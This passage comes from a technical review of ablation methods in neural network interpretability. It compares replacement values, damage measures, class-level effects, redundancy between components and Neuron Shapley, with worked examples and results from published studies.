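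Resampling a group can also create abnormal combinations out of normal values. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) prove this geometrically in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*. Suppose the activations of two neurons, plotted with the first on the horizontal axis, always fall within a circle of radius r. One input lies at the right-hand edge of the circle and another at the top. Combining the first neuron's value from the right-hand input with the second neuron's value from the top input gives a point √2 × r from the centre, outside the circle. They show that such pairs exist for every shape except a box whose sides are parallel to the axes.

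Li and Janson observe that the other neurons in a layer usually almost determine the value of any one neuron, so nearly every ablation produces a combination of activations that would not occur naturally. Grant and colleagues call such a departure harmless if the later layers respond as they would have anyway, and "pernicious" if it activates a hidden pathway, a part of the network that is inactive on natural inputs. Which label applies also depends on what the researcher wants to claim.

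They built a small network to demonstrate a hidden pathway. Four neurons, h₁ to h₄, feed three neurons in the next layer:

u₁ = ReLU(0.75h₁ + 0.25h₂ + 0.5h₄ − 0.5)

u₂ = ReLU(h₂ − 0.5)

u₃ = ReLU(h₁ + h₂ − h₃ − h₄)

ReLU keeps positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. The network picks class A if u₁ + u₂ + u₃ is above zero. The four possible inputs are (1, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1, 0) for class A, and (0, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1) for class B. The network classifies all four correctly, and u₃ is zero on each. Grant and colleagues then added the average difference between the classes to the class B inputs. Both answers changed to A, as intended, but one changed only because u₃ had become active.

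Setting only h₃ to zero in this network makes u₃ active on both class A inputs, yet all four answers stay right. The score is therefore 0, even though the network now computes its answers partly in a way it never does without the ablation.

Setting h₁ to zero makes the first class A input identical to the first class B input, so accuracy falls to 75%. No constant could do better, because those two inputs differ only in h₁. Replacing h₁ with its mean, 0.25, causes the same error and a second one. On the second class B input, u₁ becomes slightly positive and the answer changes to A, so accuracy falls to 50%. Mean ablation does more damage than zero ablation here because h₁ is zero on three of the four inputs and never takes the value 0.25.

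An obvious safeguard would be to measure how far an intervention moves the activations from normal ones, and to distrust the results when the distance is large. Liu and Chen (2026) tested this on four language models in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*. They planted pathways that were inactive on every test prompt, then altered activations to change the models' answers. They switched the planted pathways off to find which interventions had worked only because of them.

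Liu and Chen scored each distance measure by how often it gave a larger distance to a success that relied on a planted pathway than to a genuine one. Guessing would score 0.5. On a task with gendered pronouns, distances to nearby natural activations scored between 0.21 and 0.46, so the successes that relied on a planted pathway tended to be closer to natural activations than the genuine ones.

Liu and Chen got better results from a different test, in which they forced the later neurons back into the ranges they occupy in normal runs with the same answer and measured how much of the decision disappeared. The test scored 0.82 or more when the pathway pushed individual neurons out of range, but between 0.39 and 0.70 in the three larger models when only the combination of values was abnormal.

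In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful interventions relied on out-of-range activity. In Qwen2.5-7B, the share was about 30% on a grammar task for one method that searches for effective interventions. These interventions were designed to produce a particular answer, so the percentages do not apply to ablation. The distance measures can also fail for ablation, because a large departure can lie in a direction that the later layers ignore.

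### Li and Janson's comparison

Li and Janson argue that an ablation score should reflect deletion and as little spoofing as possible. They therefore replace a component with the constant that does the least damage,

a* = the c that minimises the average of L(f with the component set to c, f)

where L measures how far the output of the ablated network is from the output of the intact one. The intact network's own output serves as the target, so finding a* takes no labels. Li and Janson start from the mean and improve it by gradient descent, a method that repeatedly changes the constant in the direction that lowers the loss.

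The best constant has the lowest expected loss of any total ablation. If the replacement is random but independent of the input, its expected loss is an average of the expected losses for each value it could take, so it cannot be lower than the smallest of them. Since the best constant also contains no information about the input, any loss above that of the best constant must come from spoofing.

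They compared six methods on GPT-2 small, a language model, using sentences in which one of two named people gives something to the other and the model has to supply the recipient's name. They made the counterfactual inputs by replacing the names with other names. They ablated 156 components one at a time: 144 attention heads, which move information between words, and 12 blocks of neurons. The table leaves out the mean over counterfactual inputs, which gave results close to those of the ordinary mean.

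| Replacement | Average loss | Rank correlation with counterfactual | Optimal loss as a share of this loss (median component) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0.0584 | 0.590 | 11.1% |
| Resampling | 0.0559 | 0.828 | 17.7% |
| Mean | 0.0405 | 0.825 | 33.0% |
| Counterfactual | 0.0296 | 1 | 88.9% |
| Optimal | 0.0035 | 0.907 | 100% |

For the median component, a better constant would have avoided about 89% of the damage from zero ablation. Optimal ablation's low losses are not evidence in its favour, because the method chooses the constant that minimises the loss. The rank correlations are better evidence, because optimal ablation's ranking of components agreed most closely with that of counterfactual replacement, which Li and Janson regard as the best earlier method when suitable pairs exist. But counterfactual replacement is not a ground truth, and the result comes from one task in one small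 model. Using the mean instead of zero also raised the correlation from 0.590 to 0.825, most of the gain that optimal ablation achieved over zero, and the mean takes much less compute.

They also looked for circuits in the same model by ablating everything outside a chosen set of connections. When they kept 1,000 connections, optimal ablation gave a loss 32% lower than counterfactual replacement, 62% lower than mean ablation and 88% lower than resampling. A researcher who used resampling would therefore conclude that a small circuit explains much less of the model's behaviour than one who used optimal ablation would.

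The best constants depend on which neurons are ablated together, so every group and every random control group needs its own search. With 19 controls per group, that is 20 searches for each group, whereas mean ablation needs one set of means for the whole network. The search also needs inputs from outside the labelled set, because constants fitted to the scoring examples would make the groups look less important than they are. Li and Janson acknowledge that the search may activate mechanisms the network did not previously use for the task, and that some spoofing may remain if every possible value conveys something to the later layers.

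### Adding noise

Adding noise is a poor substitute for removal, because the score depends on how much noise the researcher adds. In the a₁/a₂ classifier, noise with a standard deviation of 1 lowers accuracy to about 69% when added to a₁ and to about 84% when added to a₂. The uninformative neuron, a₁, looks about twice as important as the informative one, a₂, only because its weight is 2 instead of 1. Scaling the noise to each neuron's standard deviation corrects this, since a₁ never varies and would get no noise. The overall noise level is still arbitrary, and it can affect which components a circuit search selects.

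Causal tracing works in the opposite direction from ablation. Researchers commonly add noise to the part of a prompt that names its subject, such as "Eiffel Tower", until the model can no longer recall a fact about it. They then restore one component's original activations and measure how much of the correct answer's probability comes back. The noise is usually three standard deviations.

Li and Janson compared this noise with replacing the subject by an optimal constant in GPT-2 XL, a larger version of the same model. The intact model gave the correct answer an average probability of 30.6%. Noise reduced this to 12.3% and the constant to 8.7%. Restoring a run of five attention layers at the last position in the prompt recovered at most 20.2% of the lost probability after noise and 42.6% after the constant. Runs centred on layers 15 to 23 recovered an average of 7.0% after noise and 1.7%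 after the constant. Noise therefore made importance appear spread over more of the model.

### Where the choice makes little difference

The choice of replacement value matters less for neurons whose activations are usually near zero. In *Investigating Neuron Ablation in Attention Heads*, Pochinkov, Pasero and Shibayama (2024) found that most of the neurons they examined were like this. A few had activation distributions with two peaks, and the mean can then fall between the peaks, at a value the neuron seldom takes. Pochinkov et al. therefore also tried "peak ablation", which sets each neuron to its most common value.

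They tested a vision transformer, an image classifier, on 1,000 ImageNet photographs after ablating a random half of its attention neurons, and repeated this for three random selections. Accuracy fell from 80.3% to 48.7% when they replaced the activations with zero, 48.7% with the mean and 47.7% with the peak. These differences are negligible because the results varied by several points between selections. Resampling lowered accuracy to 39.3%, but the replacements came from images of random pixels, which differ much more from the test photographs than another photograph would. In Mistral 7B, a language model, accuracy fell from 60.1% to 51.3% with the peak, 49.7% with the mean and 48.0% with zero.

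Pochinkov and colleagues ablated random neurons in bulk, so their results measure the total damage from each method but don't show whether the methods rank groups in the same order. Two studies from 2026 compared the methods on particular components. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* ablated the five attention heads of Llama-3.1-8B that mattered most for GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Replacing their activations with zero lowered performance by 40.6%, and replacing them with the mean lowered it by 36.3%, a gap smaller than the variation between samples of the data. Ablating five random heads lowered it by about 6%.

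*Beyond Importance* (2026) tested 24 groups of components in GPT-2 small on recalling facts, using 500 pairs of prompts. The same group ranked first under zero, mean and swapped activations, although effect sizes depended on the method. Groups with very large effects thus seem to stand out whichever replacement is used. Li and Janson's lower correlation for zero ablation was calculated over all 156 components, including the many with small effects.

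### The case for zero

Zero is still a common choice, partly because it needs no reference inputs or search. It is also the same for every dataset, so scores from two hospitals do not differ merely because each used its own mean activations as replacements. Oikarinen and Weng (2024), in *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, set each channel of ResNet-50 to zero in turn, using the ImageNet validation images.

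Zero is also the normal "off" value for some neurons. A ReLU neuron that detects a rare object outputs zero on most images, so later layers often received that value in training. Networks trained with dropout have also learned to work with randomly chosen neurons set to zero. Li and Janson accept that zero ablation accurately measures the effect of deletion in such networks, but they expect dropout to spread computation across more components, which makes it harder to assign a role to any one of them.

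For other neurons, zero has no special meaning, as *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) notes even though its main experiments use zero ablation. In the a₁/a₂ classifier, for example, we can subtract 3 from a₁ and change the −6 in the formula to 0 without changing the classifier's answer on any input. This shift lowers a₁'s zero-ablation score from 0.5 to 0, while its mean-ablation score is 0 in both versions.

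The other main argument for zero is that it matches what happens when an engineer removes a neuron from the network. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (García-Carrasco, Maté and Trujillo, 2024) confirms this for transformers, the usual design for language models. Each component of a transformer adds its output to a running total, so zeroing a component is equivalent to deleting it. But mean ablation is equivalent to deleting the component and adding a constant, which saves almost as much computation. An engineer could delete a₁ from the example in this way and lose no accuracy. The argument therefore supports zero only if the engineer doesn't intend to add a constant, and even then retraining after the removal might supply it.

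Mean ablation can have too small an effect to be useful. In preliminary tests, *Thinking Sparks!* found that the versions that were practical to run often barely distinguished one group of attention heads from another. It used zero ablation instead, and treated a large score only as evidence that the model depends on the heads in some way. The choice of replacement can also affect methods that estimate scores without running every ablation. *Matryoshka attribution* (2026) reports that gradient-based methods that did well with swapped activations did much less well with zero.

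Computing both zero and mean scores takes roughly twice as many runs but no extra labels. A group with a high zero score and a mean score near 0 probably supplies a constant that later layers depend on, as a₁ does. If both scores are high, the group's response to the input probably matters too.

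## How to measure the damage

An ablated network still produces one output per class for every example, and the researcher has to turn those outputs into a score. Accuracy uses very little of the information in them, because it depends only on whether the correct class has the largest output. Other measures use the sizes of the outputs, the rank of the correct class, or the results on each class separately, and they can give different results about which groups matter.

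Two of these measures need a formula. Let z_c be the network's output for class c, and y the correct class. The margin is the lead of the correct class over its strongest rival:

m = z_y − (the largest z_c among the other classes)

The network is right when m is above zero and wrong when it is below. Cross-entropy loss, the quantity that most classifiers minimise in training, first turns the outputs into probabilities that add up to 1,

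p_c = exp(z_c) / Σ exp(z_k)

and then takes −log p_y. The loss is 0 if the correct class has a probability of 1, and it grows without limit as that probability approaches 0.

In the table, p stands for the intact network's probabilities and q for the ablated network's.

| Measure | What it records | Needs labels? |
|---|---|---|
| Overall accuracy | Fall in the share of correct answers | Yes |
| Class score | Fall in the share of correct answers on one class | Yes |
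| Largest class score | Class score of the worst-hit class | Yes |
| Range of class scores | Largest class score minus the smallest | Yes |
| Rank | Places that the correct class falls in the order of outputs | Yes |
| Loss | Rise in the average of −log p_y | Yes |
| Margin | Fall in the average of m | Yes |
| Flip rate | Share of examples on which the top class changes | No |
| Answer shift | ½ Σ \|p_c − q_c\|, averaged over examples | No |
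| KL divergence | Σ p_c log(p_c / q_c), averaged over examples | No |

Hayne and colleagues used the rank of the correct class, which is convenient for networks with hundreds of classes because it keeps changing after the answer has become wrong. But a fall of one place, from first to second, makes the answer wrong, while a fall of a hundred places, from 200th to 300th, makes no practical difference.

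### Near misses and confident errors

Suppose a network with two classes classifies an image correctly with a margin of 5, and ablating a group lowers the margin to 1. The answer is still right, so the drop in accuracy is 0. But the probability of the correct class has fallen from 99.3% to 73.1%, and the loss has risen from 0.007 to 0.313. A further disturbance will now cause an error if it lowers the margin by more than 1, whereas before the ablation it would have had to lower it by more than 5.

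Accuracy can therefore give no credit to a group that contributes 4.9 to the margin and full credit to one that contributes 5.1. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) makes a similar point about experiments that try to change a language model's answer by replacing some of its activations. It treats a 50% fall in the original answer's lead as significant even if almost none of the model's answers change.

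Loss rises even when ablation only brings images close to being misclassified, but a few badly misclassified images can dominate the average. Suppose a network correctly classifies 100 images, each with a margin of 5. Ablating group A lowers the margin to 1 on every image. Ablating group B lowers it to −15 on two images and doesn't change the other 98.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy score | 0 | 0.02 |
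| Fall in average margin | 4.0 | 0.4 |
| Rise in average loss | 0.31 | 0.30 |

Groups A and B are almost equally important when scored by loss, but group B's score comes entirely from two confident errors. It would be zero on a labelled set without those two images. Listing the change in loss for each example is enough to show this. The median rise in loss also separates the groups, since it is 0.31 for group A and 0 for group B.

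Loss depends on the scale of the outputs as well. Doubling every output changes no answers but makes each error more costly. If an ablation merely shrinks the outputs, a wrong answer with a margin of −15 might move to −1. Its loss would fall from 15 to 1.3, and the group would look harmful although the answer is still wrong. Oikarinen and Weng reduce this problem by rescaling the outputs before they compute losses, a step known as temperature calibration. They then combine accuracy and loss in one score, which over a whole dataset comes to

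impact = ½ × [(fall in correct answers / correct answers of the intact network) + (rise in total loss / total loss of the intact network)]

Combining the two measures does not protect against confident errors if the intact network's loss is very small. For group B, without rescaling, the first term in the brackets is 0.02 and the second is about 45.

The average margin can also hide damage. If an ablation raises the margin from 5 to 9 on half of the images and lowers it from 2 to −2 on the other half, the average stays the same while accuracy falls from 100% to 50%. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, trust the margin more than the other measures, but they warn that it can also improve when an intervention breaks the model. On an example the network gets wrong, damage that makes all the outputs more alike brings the negative margin closer to zero.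 They recommend computing several measures, since this takes little compute compared with running the network.

### Damage to particular classes

Overall accuracy is the average of the accuracies on each class, weighted by each class's share of the labelled set, so the large losses that Zhou and colleagues found on particular classes barely changed it.

Zhou and colleagues trained two image classifiers, AlexNet and ResNet18, on ImageNet and on Places, the scene photograph dataset used for the bed and waterfall results. They ablated one neuron at a time by setting its weights and bias to zero, and scored each ablation on images not used in training.

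In the three most closely examined layers of the Places AlexNet, no single ablation lowered overall accuracy by as much as one percentage point. In the last convolutional layer, however, more than half of the neurons scored above 10 points on at least one class. Overall scores can be this small because they average over 365 classes. The bed neuron's overall score of 0.2 points is equivalent to a total of 73 points across all classes, and two classes alone lost 38.

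The classes most affected by removing a neuron usually made sense given what it responds to. The neuron that responds to waterfalls also mattered for fountains and hot springs. Removing one that responds to trade signs on a white background hurt the classification of ambulances, tow trucks and pop bottles.

A neuron's largest class score can be small because the network has spread its information about a class over many neurons. When Zhou and colleagues added dropout to the last convolutional layer, the largest class scores fell sharply for all the neurons in that layer and rose in the layer below. Batch normalisation, which standardises activations during training, lowered the largest class scores in every layer.

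Meyes and colleagues found a similar contrast between layers in VGG-19. For each filter in a layer, they ablated a group made up of that filter and the filters with the most similar weights, totalling 1%, 5%, 10% or 25% of the layer. They measured ordinary accuracy and top-5 accuracy, which counts an answer as right if the correct class is among the five highest outputs. On average, ablating filters in two of the deeper layers reduced accuracy most. But one class lost much more accuracy than the average when they ablated 10% of either of two earlier layers, and less than the average when they ablated filters in one of those two deeper layers.

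In a second study, *Under the Hood of Neural Networks* (2020), Meyes, Waubert de Puiseau and colleagues trained three copies of a small convolutional network, one each on handwritten digits, Japanese characters and pictures of clothing. Ablating a small share of a layer made little difference, so they removed a random half of its neurons, repeated this 100 times and averaged the changes for each class. One ablation of the Japanese-character network's first layer reduced accuracy by 30.9 points on one character and by 0.4 on another.

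Ablation tended to do more damage to the classes on which the intact networks performed worse, as expected if those classes had smaller margins. With only ten classes per dataset, though, none of the three correlations (0.60, 0.48 and 0.26) was statistically significant.

The 2020 study also tried to express how concentrated a neuron's effect is with a single number:

ablation effect selectivity = (Δ_max − Δ_rest) / (Δ_max + Δ_rest)

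Here Δ_max is the highest change in accuracy on any class and Δ_rest is the average change on the other classes. The formula has the same form as the selectivity index for activations, but changes in accuracy can have opposite signs, which can bring the denominator close to zero. If Δ_max is 6, changing Δ_rest from −4 to −5 raises the result from 5 to 11. Meyes and colleagues rescaled the positive and negative values separately to lie between 0 and 1, but this doesn't remove the instability.

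The range of class scores avoids the division, but it doesn't distinguish a loss of 20 points on one class from a loss of 10 on one and a gain of 10 on another. It is safer to report the class scores themselves, with the number of examples behind each, because a score based on a few examples is very noisy.

### Comparing outputs without labels

The last three measures in the first table compare the ablated network with the intact one without using the correct answers, so a researcher can compute them on any number of unlabelled examples. Much of the evidence about them comes from compression, in which engineers store a model's weights less precisely or remove parts of the model to save computation.

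Compression can change many answers without changing accuracy. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026) examined 1,707 comparisons between a compressed model and its original, and accuracy was identical in 145 of them. In half of these, more than 7% of the answers had switched between right and wrong. In the most extreme case, on a test of 198 questions, 34 answers went from right to wrong and 34 from wrong to right.

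Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues (2024) ran a test closer to ablation in *Accuracy is Not All You Need*. They dropped more and more of the last layers of the language model Llama2-13b and tested it on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions. Accuracy barely changed, but the share of answers that switched between right and wrong rose almost in proportion to the number of layers dropped.

Dutta and colleagues count a flip only when an answer switches between right and wrong, which requires labels. *Sirius-Tiamat* (2026), a study of small decision models, counts any change in the top answer, so it can use unlabelled examples. It also reruns the uncompressed model with the examples in different batches and orders, to see how many answers change when the model is unchanged.

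The label-free flip rate also limits the accuracy score, since accuracy can't change unless answers do. Suppose ablating a group changes the answer on 100 of 10,000 unlabelled images. Accuracy on the 10,000 can have changed by at most one percentage point in either direction. Labelling just the 100 changed images would give the exact accuracy score on all 10,000, because the ablation doesn't affect whether the other 9,900 answers are correct. This saves less labelling when there are many groups to score, since each ablation changes the answers on different images.

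Answer shift and KL divergence also pick up changes too small to flip an answer. In Dutta and colleagues' MMLU experiments, KL divergence and the flip rate ranked compressed models almost identically, with a Spearman correlation of 0.981. None of the three measures can be negative, so they show how much a group affects the outputs but not whether it helps.

Oikarinen and Weng use labels to compute a similar total, adding up the size of a neuron's impact on each image regardless of sign. In ResNet-50, the 2% of images that activated a neuron most accounted for only about 10% of this total on average.

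### Why a score can be negative

In both studies, Meyes and colleagues found that some ablations raised accuracy on some classes. In the digit network, removing neuron 3 raised accuracy on the digit 5. In VGG-19, top-5 accuracy rose for some classes, especially when the ablation was small and the layer mattered little overall. In the clothing network, removing certain neurons raised accuracy on pullovers, but removing any of the neurons that mainly affected trousers lowered accuracy.

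Sometimes the group pushes the network towards wrong answers, and the choice of measure can hide this. GPT-2 small has two attention heads that lower its performance at naming the recipient of a gift. In *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, Zhang and Nanda (2023) altered each prompt so that the correct name had an average probability of only 0.03, then restored the original activations of one head at a time. A harmful head could lower that probability by at most 0.03, which was barely enough to stand out from the other heads, and they detected only one of the two. They detected both when they measured the difference between the network's outputs for the correct and incorrect names, which has no such lower limit.

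Accuracy also has a floor and a ceiling. In the audio study by Kawamura and colleagues, no ablation could have improved accuracy on classical music or jazz, because the intact model already classified both perfectly.

A group can also help with one task and hinder another. *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models* (2026) examined reward models, which score a chatbot's answers during training. In a model trained to judge harmlessness, ablating the neurons associated with harmlessness lowered accuracy on harmlessness tests by an average of 12 points, but slightly raised it on helpfulness tests. In such cases, the sign of the group's score depends on the mix of tasks or classes in the labelled set.

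Chance is another possible cause, since any disturbance will correct some wrong answers. Dutta and colleagues measured the gap in probability between a model's first and second choices. For Llama2-70b on MMLU, the gap averaged 0.758 when the answer was right and 0.434 when it was wrong. Wrong answers were therefore easier to change, and one form of compression altered 13.2% of them but only 5.0% of the right ones. With four options, a wrong answer that changes has roughly a one in three chance of becoming right.

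On a small labelled set, corrections can outnumber new errors by luck. If an ablation corrects 6 answers and spoils 4, the score is negative, but a fair coin gives six or more heads in ten tosses 38% of the time. Looking at many classes makes such results even more likely. Zhou and colleagues found that ablating many neurons gave slight gains on a few classes with no apparent connection to what the neuron detects, which is what chance would produce.

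The gain on the digit 5 is too large to be chance, since the test set has roughly 900 images of that digit. The intact network got at least 91.4% of each digit right, so it misclassified at most 8.6% of the 5s. A gain of 5.7 points therefore removed at least 66% of those errors. Overall accuracy fell sharply at the same time. A network that had begun to answer "5" much more often would produce the same pattern.

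### Telling a shifted threshold from a real gain

Ablation can raise the output for one class, or lower the outputs for the others, by a nearly constant amount. This shifts the decision threshold, so the network chooses that class more often. Accuracy rises on that class and falls on the others, even if the network is no better at telling the classes apart.

The simplest check is a confusion matrix, which counts how often the model gives each answer for each correct class. This invented example has 50 images of each class.

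| Correct class | Intact: answers A | Intact: answers B | Ablated: answers A | Ablated: answers B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 10 | 48 | 2 |
| B | 5 | 45 | 15 | 35 |

Ablating the group makes the network answer A 63 times instead of 45, with 8 more images of A correct and 10 more images of B wrong. The class score for A is −0.16, so the group appears to harm recognition of A. But if that were its only effect, ablation could have corrected the 8 images without adding errors on B.

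Accuracy on a single class doesn't measure the damage that ablation does to other classes. *Quantitative Performance Assessment of CNN Units via Topological Entropy Calculation* (2021) reports that ablating selected neurons raised accuracy on a single class from 0.759 to 0.945. A network that assigned every input to that class would have an accuracy of 1 on it, even though it would misclassify every input from the other classes.

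To remove the effect of the threshold, a researcher can compute the area under the ROC curve (AUC) from the difference z_A − z_B for every image of A or B. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen image of A has a larger difference than a randomly chosen image of B, with ties counting as half. It is 1 for perfect separation and 0.5 for guessing. Adding a constant to either output changes every difference by the same amount, so the AUC stays the same.

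In the a₁/a₂ classifier, setting a₁ to zero moves the left-hand side of the formula from +1 to −5 for class A and from −1 to −7 for class B. Every class A example still scores above every class B example, so the AUC stays at 1. Accuracy falls only because the threshold no longer separates the two classes.

If accuracy on A rises and the AUC doesn't change, the ablation probably shifted the threshold. If the AUC also rises, and by more than it does for random control groups, the group was probably making A and B harder to tell apart. If the AUC falls, the ablation made the network worse at telling A from B, and the threshold shift hid the damage to A. In a network with many classes, the researcher has to repeat this for each pair that stands out in the confusion matrix, because the AUC for A and B doesn't count errors involving a third class.

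The researcher can also undo the shift without labels. In the example, they would subtract a constant from the ablated network's output for A until the network again answered A 45 times. If the ablation only moved the threshold, this would return accuracy on both classes to its original level.

Comparing zero ablation with mean ablation also helps, because a gain that appears only with zero ablation probably comes from removing the group's constant contribution.

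## Groups that back each other up or depend on each other

An ablation score measures the damage from losing one group while all the others still work, so the scores of two groups don't necessarily add up to the damage from losing both.

Suppose a classifier is 90% accurate when intact and 50% accurate without groups 1 and 2. Its accuracy is v(1,2) with both groups present, v(1) with only group 1, v(2) with only group 2, and v(none) with neither. The ablation score of group 1 is v(1,2) − v(2). The table shows three ways the same joint loss of 40 points can arise.

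| | v(1,2) | v(1) | v(2) | v(none) | Score of each group | Sum of the two scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either group is enough | 90 | 90 | 90 | 50 | 0 | 0 |
| Both groups are needed | 90 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 40 | 80 |
| Each group adds its own share | 90 | 70 | 70 | 50 | 20 | 40 |

If either group is enough on its own, the groups are redundant and both score zero. An engineer who deleted every group with a zero score would delete both and lose 40 points. If both groups are needed, each scores 40, and adding the scores counts the same 40 points twice.

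The interaction between the groups tells these cases apart:

interaction = v(1,2) − v(1) − v(2) + v(none)

The sum of two groups' separate scores minus the score for ablating both together is −40 points for the redundant groups, +40 for the groups that need each other, and 0 when each group adds its own share. If the separate scores are already known, calculating this takes only one more ablation per pair.

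Testing every pair of 100 groups means ablating 4,950 pairs, and it can still miss redundancy. If any one of three groups is enough for the task, removing two of them doesn't reduce performance, so every pair among the three has an interaction of zero.

### Identical neurons can look redundant or indispensable

*Understanding Individual Neuron Importance Using Information Theory* (Amjad, Liu and Geiger, 2018) gives two examples that show why studying neurons one at a time can't reveal whether they back each other up or depend on each other. In one, two binary neurons together determine the class, which is A when exactly one of them is on. Neither neuron alone carries any information about the class. On a balanced labelled set, ablating either neuron would cut accuracy from 100% to 50%, and ablating both would leave it at 50%.

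Two neurons may always have the same output. Amjad and colleagues call such neurons redundant, since either could replace the other if someone adjusted the outgoing weights. Ablation doesn't adjust those weights, so the scores depend on how the next layer uses the copies. Suppose each neuron outputs 1 for class A and 0 for class B, and the network picks A when their sum is above 0.5. Setting one neuron to zero then changes no answers. If the threshold is 1.5 instead, setting either to zero makes the network always answer B. The neurons carry the same information in both networks, but each scores 0 in the first and 50 points in the second.

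Restoring groups one at a time is another way to examine a joint effect. If either of two groups is enough, restoring one should repair all the damage. *Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* (2026) applied this test to 54 lesions, each a set of attention heads whose removal gave a chosen target class a high probability. In the 50 lesions with two or more heads, removing a single head never reached the target. This is partly because the procedure added more heads only if no single head was sufficient.

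Restoring heads was more informative. With the lesions in place, the models answered a median of 4 out of 15 test items correctly. This rose to 5.5 with the best single head restored and to 8 with all of them restored. If the heads were simply redundant, restoring one would have given nearly full recovery. Each head seems to do part of the task, so the model can lose any one of them but needs more than one.

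### Dividing the credit with Shapley values

The Shapley value comes from game theory, where it divides a joint reward among players. Ghorbani and Zou (2020), in *Neuron Shapley*, treat neurons as the players and the network's performance as the reward. For a network with a set N of neurons, the value of neuron i is

φᵢ = (1/|N|) Σ [V(S ∪ {i}) − V(S)] / C(|N| − 1, |S|)

where the sum runs over every set S that leaves out neuron i, V(S) is the performance with only the neurons in S working, and C(|N| − 1, |S|) is the number of such sets of the same size as S. In words, we average the neuron's contribution over all sets of a given size, then average over the sizes. This gives the same result as adding the neurons in every possible order and averaging how much performance rises when neuron i joins.

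Two groups can be added in only two orders. If either group is enough on its own, group 1 adds 40 points when it comes first and 0 when it comes second. If both are needed, it adds 0 when it comes first and 40 when it comes second. The Shapley value is the average over the two orders, which is 20 in both cases, so it cannot distinguish redundancy from joint dependence.

The proof in Ghorbani and Zou's appendix shows where the difference goes. It breaks performance into one part for every set of neurons R,

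c(R) = Σ (−1)^(|R| − |T|) V(T)

summed over all the subsets T of R. For a pair, c(R) is the interaction. The Shapley value divides each part equally among the members of R. For the redundant groups, group 1 has a part of its own worth 40 points and half of an interaction of −40, which makes 20. For the groups that need each other, it has a part of its own worth 0 and half of an interaction of +40, which also makes 20.

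Ghorbani and Zou choose this formula because it is the only one with all the properties they want. The values add up to the total performance to be divided, 40 points in the example. A neuron that never changes performance gets zero, and two interchangeable neurons get equal values. If two performance measures are added together, each neuron's value for the sum is the sum of its values for the two measures. Because of this last property, hospitals that cannot share their images could each compute values separately and pool only the results.

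### Three shortcuts in Neuron Shapley

The number of sets doubles with every neuron, so nobody can compute the formula exactly for a large network. Ghorbani and Zou estimate it with three shortcuts:

1. They put the neurons in a random order and ablate them one by one, replacing each with its mean output. Each neuron's contribution in that order is the drop in performance when it goes. The estimate is its average over many orders.
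2. They stop early. Once performance falls below a set threshold, they count the contributions of all the remaining neurons as zero. Removing about 10% of the filters at random is enough to break Inception-v3, an image classifier, so this saves most of the work.
3. They concentrate the sampling on neurons near the cut-off. If the aim is to find the top 100, the algorithm keeps a confidence interval for every neuron and goes on sampling only those whose interval still contains the 100th-largest value.

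In SqueezeNet, a smaller network, the third shortcut needed only 8.7% as many samples as plain random sampling, and the two sets of values had a rank correlation of 0.988. The whole procedure still takes a lot of computation, and for Inception-v3 it took 21 hours on 100 machines with 12 processor cores each.

The early collapse also affects how Shapley values divide credit in a large network. Suppose accuracy drops to zero once 10% of the neurons are removed. A neuron then gets credit only from removal orders that place it in the first tenth. If two neurons back each other up, removing them does damage only when both fall in that tenth, which happens in about 1% of random orders. If they need each other, damage occurs when either one does, which happens in about 19% of orders. For the same amount of damage, the second pair therefore gets about 19 times as much credit as the first. The tie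 in the two-group example does not hold in such a network, where redundant neurons get low Shapley values as well as low ablation scores.

### What Neuron Shapley found

Inception-v3 has 17,216 filters before its output layer. When Ghorbani and Zou removed the 10 with the highest Shapley values, accuracy on ImageNet fell from 74% to 38%. Removing the top 20 reduced it to 8%, and removing the top 30 reduced it to chance. Removing 20 random filters made no difference.

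The random filters came from the whole network, while the top 100 were more often in the early layers. But this difference in depth alone can hardly explain a fall from 74% to 8%.

They also looked for filters that matter to particular classes (carousel, zebra, police van and dumbbell). For each class, removing 40 filters made the network recognise far fewer of that class's images but left overall accuracy intact. Removing filters with high Shapley values did more damage than removing those with high single-ablation scores, large weights or large activations.

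Negative values can identify filters worth removing. Ghorbani and Zou trained SqueezeNet to classify faces as male or female, then scored its filters on PPB, a dataset with equal numbers of black and white men and women. Removing the filters with the most negative values raised accuracy on black women from 54.7% to 81.9% and average accuracy from 84.9% to 91.7%. Accuracy on the original kind of test image fell slightly.

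In another experiment, they scored each filter by how much it helped an attacker who makes tiny changes to an image so that the network gives a wrong answer of the attacker's choice. Removing 16 filters cut the attack's success rate from nearly 100% to 0.1%, while accuracy on unaltered images fell from 74% to 67%. An attacker who knew which filters were gone could still design a new attack that worked.

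A network trained with dropout, which encourages redundancy, had values closer to zero and withstood the removal of its top filters better. Removing its top 30 filters still destroyed its performance.

In most of these experiments, Ghorbani and Zou used different images to choose the filters and to measure the effect:

| Experiment | Images for choosing filters | Images for measuring the effect |
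|---|---|---|
| Overall accuracy | 25,000 | 25,000 others |
| Accuracy on one class | 25 of that class | 25 others of that class |
| Faces | Half of PPB | The other half |
| Attacks | ImageNet images, number not stated | No separate set stated |

The class experiment is the closest to the problem of a small labelled set. For "carousel", removing the top 10 filters by Shapley value reduced accuracy to 20%, and removing the top 20 reduced it to 8%. When the filters were chosen by conductance, a gradient-based method, accuracy was 64% and 40%. With 25 test images, the Shapley results correspond to 5 and 2 correct answers, and the conductance results to 16 and 10.

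Those gaps are too large for one or two unusual pictures to explain. But Ghorbani and Zou used more than the 25 scoring images to find the filters. They had first excluded the 20% of filters that contributed most to overall accuracy, using the values they had computed on 25,000 images. Somebody with only 25 labelled images could not have done this.

### More orders do not replace more labels

The error of an estimated Shapley value has two parts:

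estimate − population value = (estimate − exact value on D) + (exact value on D − population value)

where D is the labelled set. The first bracket is the error from trying only some of the possible orders, and more computing reduces it. The second is the error from having only some of the possible examples, which no amount of computing reduces.

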